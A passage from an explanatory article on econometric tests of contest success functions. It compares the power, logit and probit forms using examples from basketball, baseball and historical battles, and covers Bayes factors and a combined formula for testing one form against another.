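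Jia and Skaperdas recommend two remedies. Researchers can look for an instrumental variable, which affects the result only by changing spending. They can also drop contests in which the likely result changed the players' effort. In a study of professional basketball, Jia left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players at that stage, and games after 31 March, when some teams had nothing left to play for. However, the stronger team probably won many of the one-sided games, so excluding them may make strength seem less decisive.

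Equilibrium play also makes R harder to estimate. When players in a power-form Blotto game agree on the battlefields' values and R is at most 1, the ratio of their spending is the same on every battlefield. The points on the graph then all have the same ln(x/y), so they cannot determine the slope. To estimate R, researchers need games with different budget ratios or players who make mistakes.

R may also change over time. Rotte and Schmidt divided the period since 1600 into seven eras of military technology, and a single estimate of R for the whole period could be wrong for every era.

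### Testing the two forms against each other

Researchers need a very large number of contests to tell the power form from the logit form when the contests are all of similar size. Suppose the power form with R = 1 is correct, so A wins 60% of the time at both 60 against 40 and 66 against 44. A logit form that fits the smaller contests predicts 61% for the larger ones. Even if researchers knew the win rate at 60 against 40 exactly, they would need about 20,000 contests at 66 against 44 to have an 80% chance of rejecting the logit form at the 5% significance level. At 120 against 80, where the logit form predicts 69%, about 200 contests would be enough.

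Jia and Skaperdas write that the power, logit and probit forms are practically indistinguishable when fitted to data from other fields. A 1965 study found that the probit form predicted better in three data sets, while a 1966 study found that the logit form predicted better in six. In 1990, Stern found little difference between them in a season of baseball results.

These studies compare the logit form with the similar probit form, not with the power form. Baseball results also cannot distinguish the power form from the logit form if the researcher estimates each team's strength from its wins and losses, because the estimate could be of either strength or its logarithm. Testing one form against the other requires a measure of effort that is independent of the wins and losses.

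Jia used Bayes factors to compare all three forms on the basketball data. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed results under one model divided by their probability under another, with each probability averaged over the plausible values of that model's parameters. The observed results were most probable under the probit form.

Jia also proposed a more direct test, using a formula that includes both the power and the logit form. Without bias and one additional constant, it is

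ln(p/(1 − p)) = R·(x^(1−γ) − y^(1−γ))/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0 this is the logit form, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes the power form. Researchers can therefore estimate γ to see whether it is closer to 0 or 1. If A wins 60% of the time at 60 against 40, the formula predicts that at 120 against 80 A will win 69% of the time when γ = 0, 64% when γ = 0.5, and 60% when γ is close to 1.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, applied a similar combined formula to battles. According to Jia and Skaperdas, Hwang found that the power form fits the European wars of the seventeenth century. This counts against Hirshleifer's view that the logit form describes fighting better, at least for that period and with troop numbers as the measure of effort. Hwang also used battles from the Second World War, but the data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power. The logit form requires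 the difference, so these battles cannot be used to test which form fits better.
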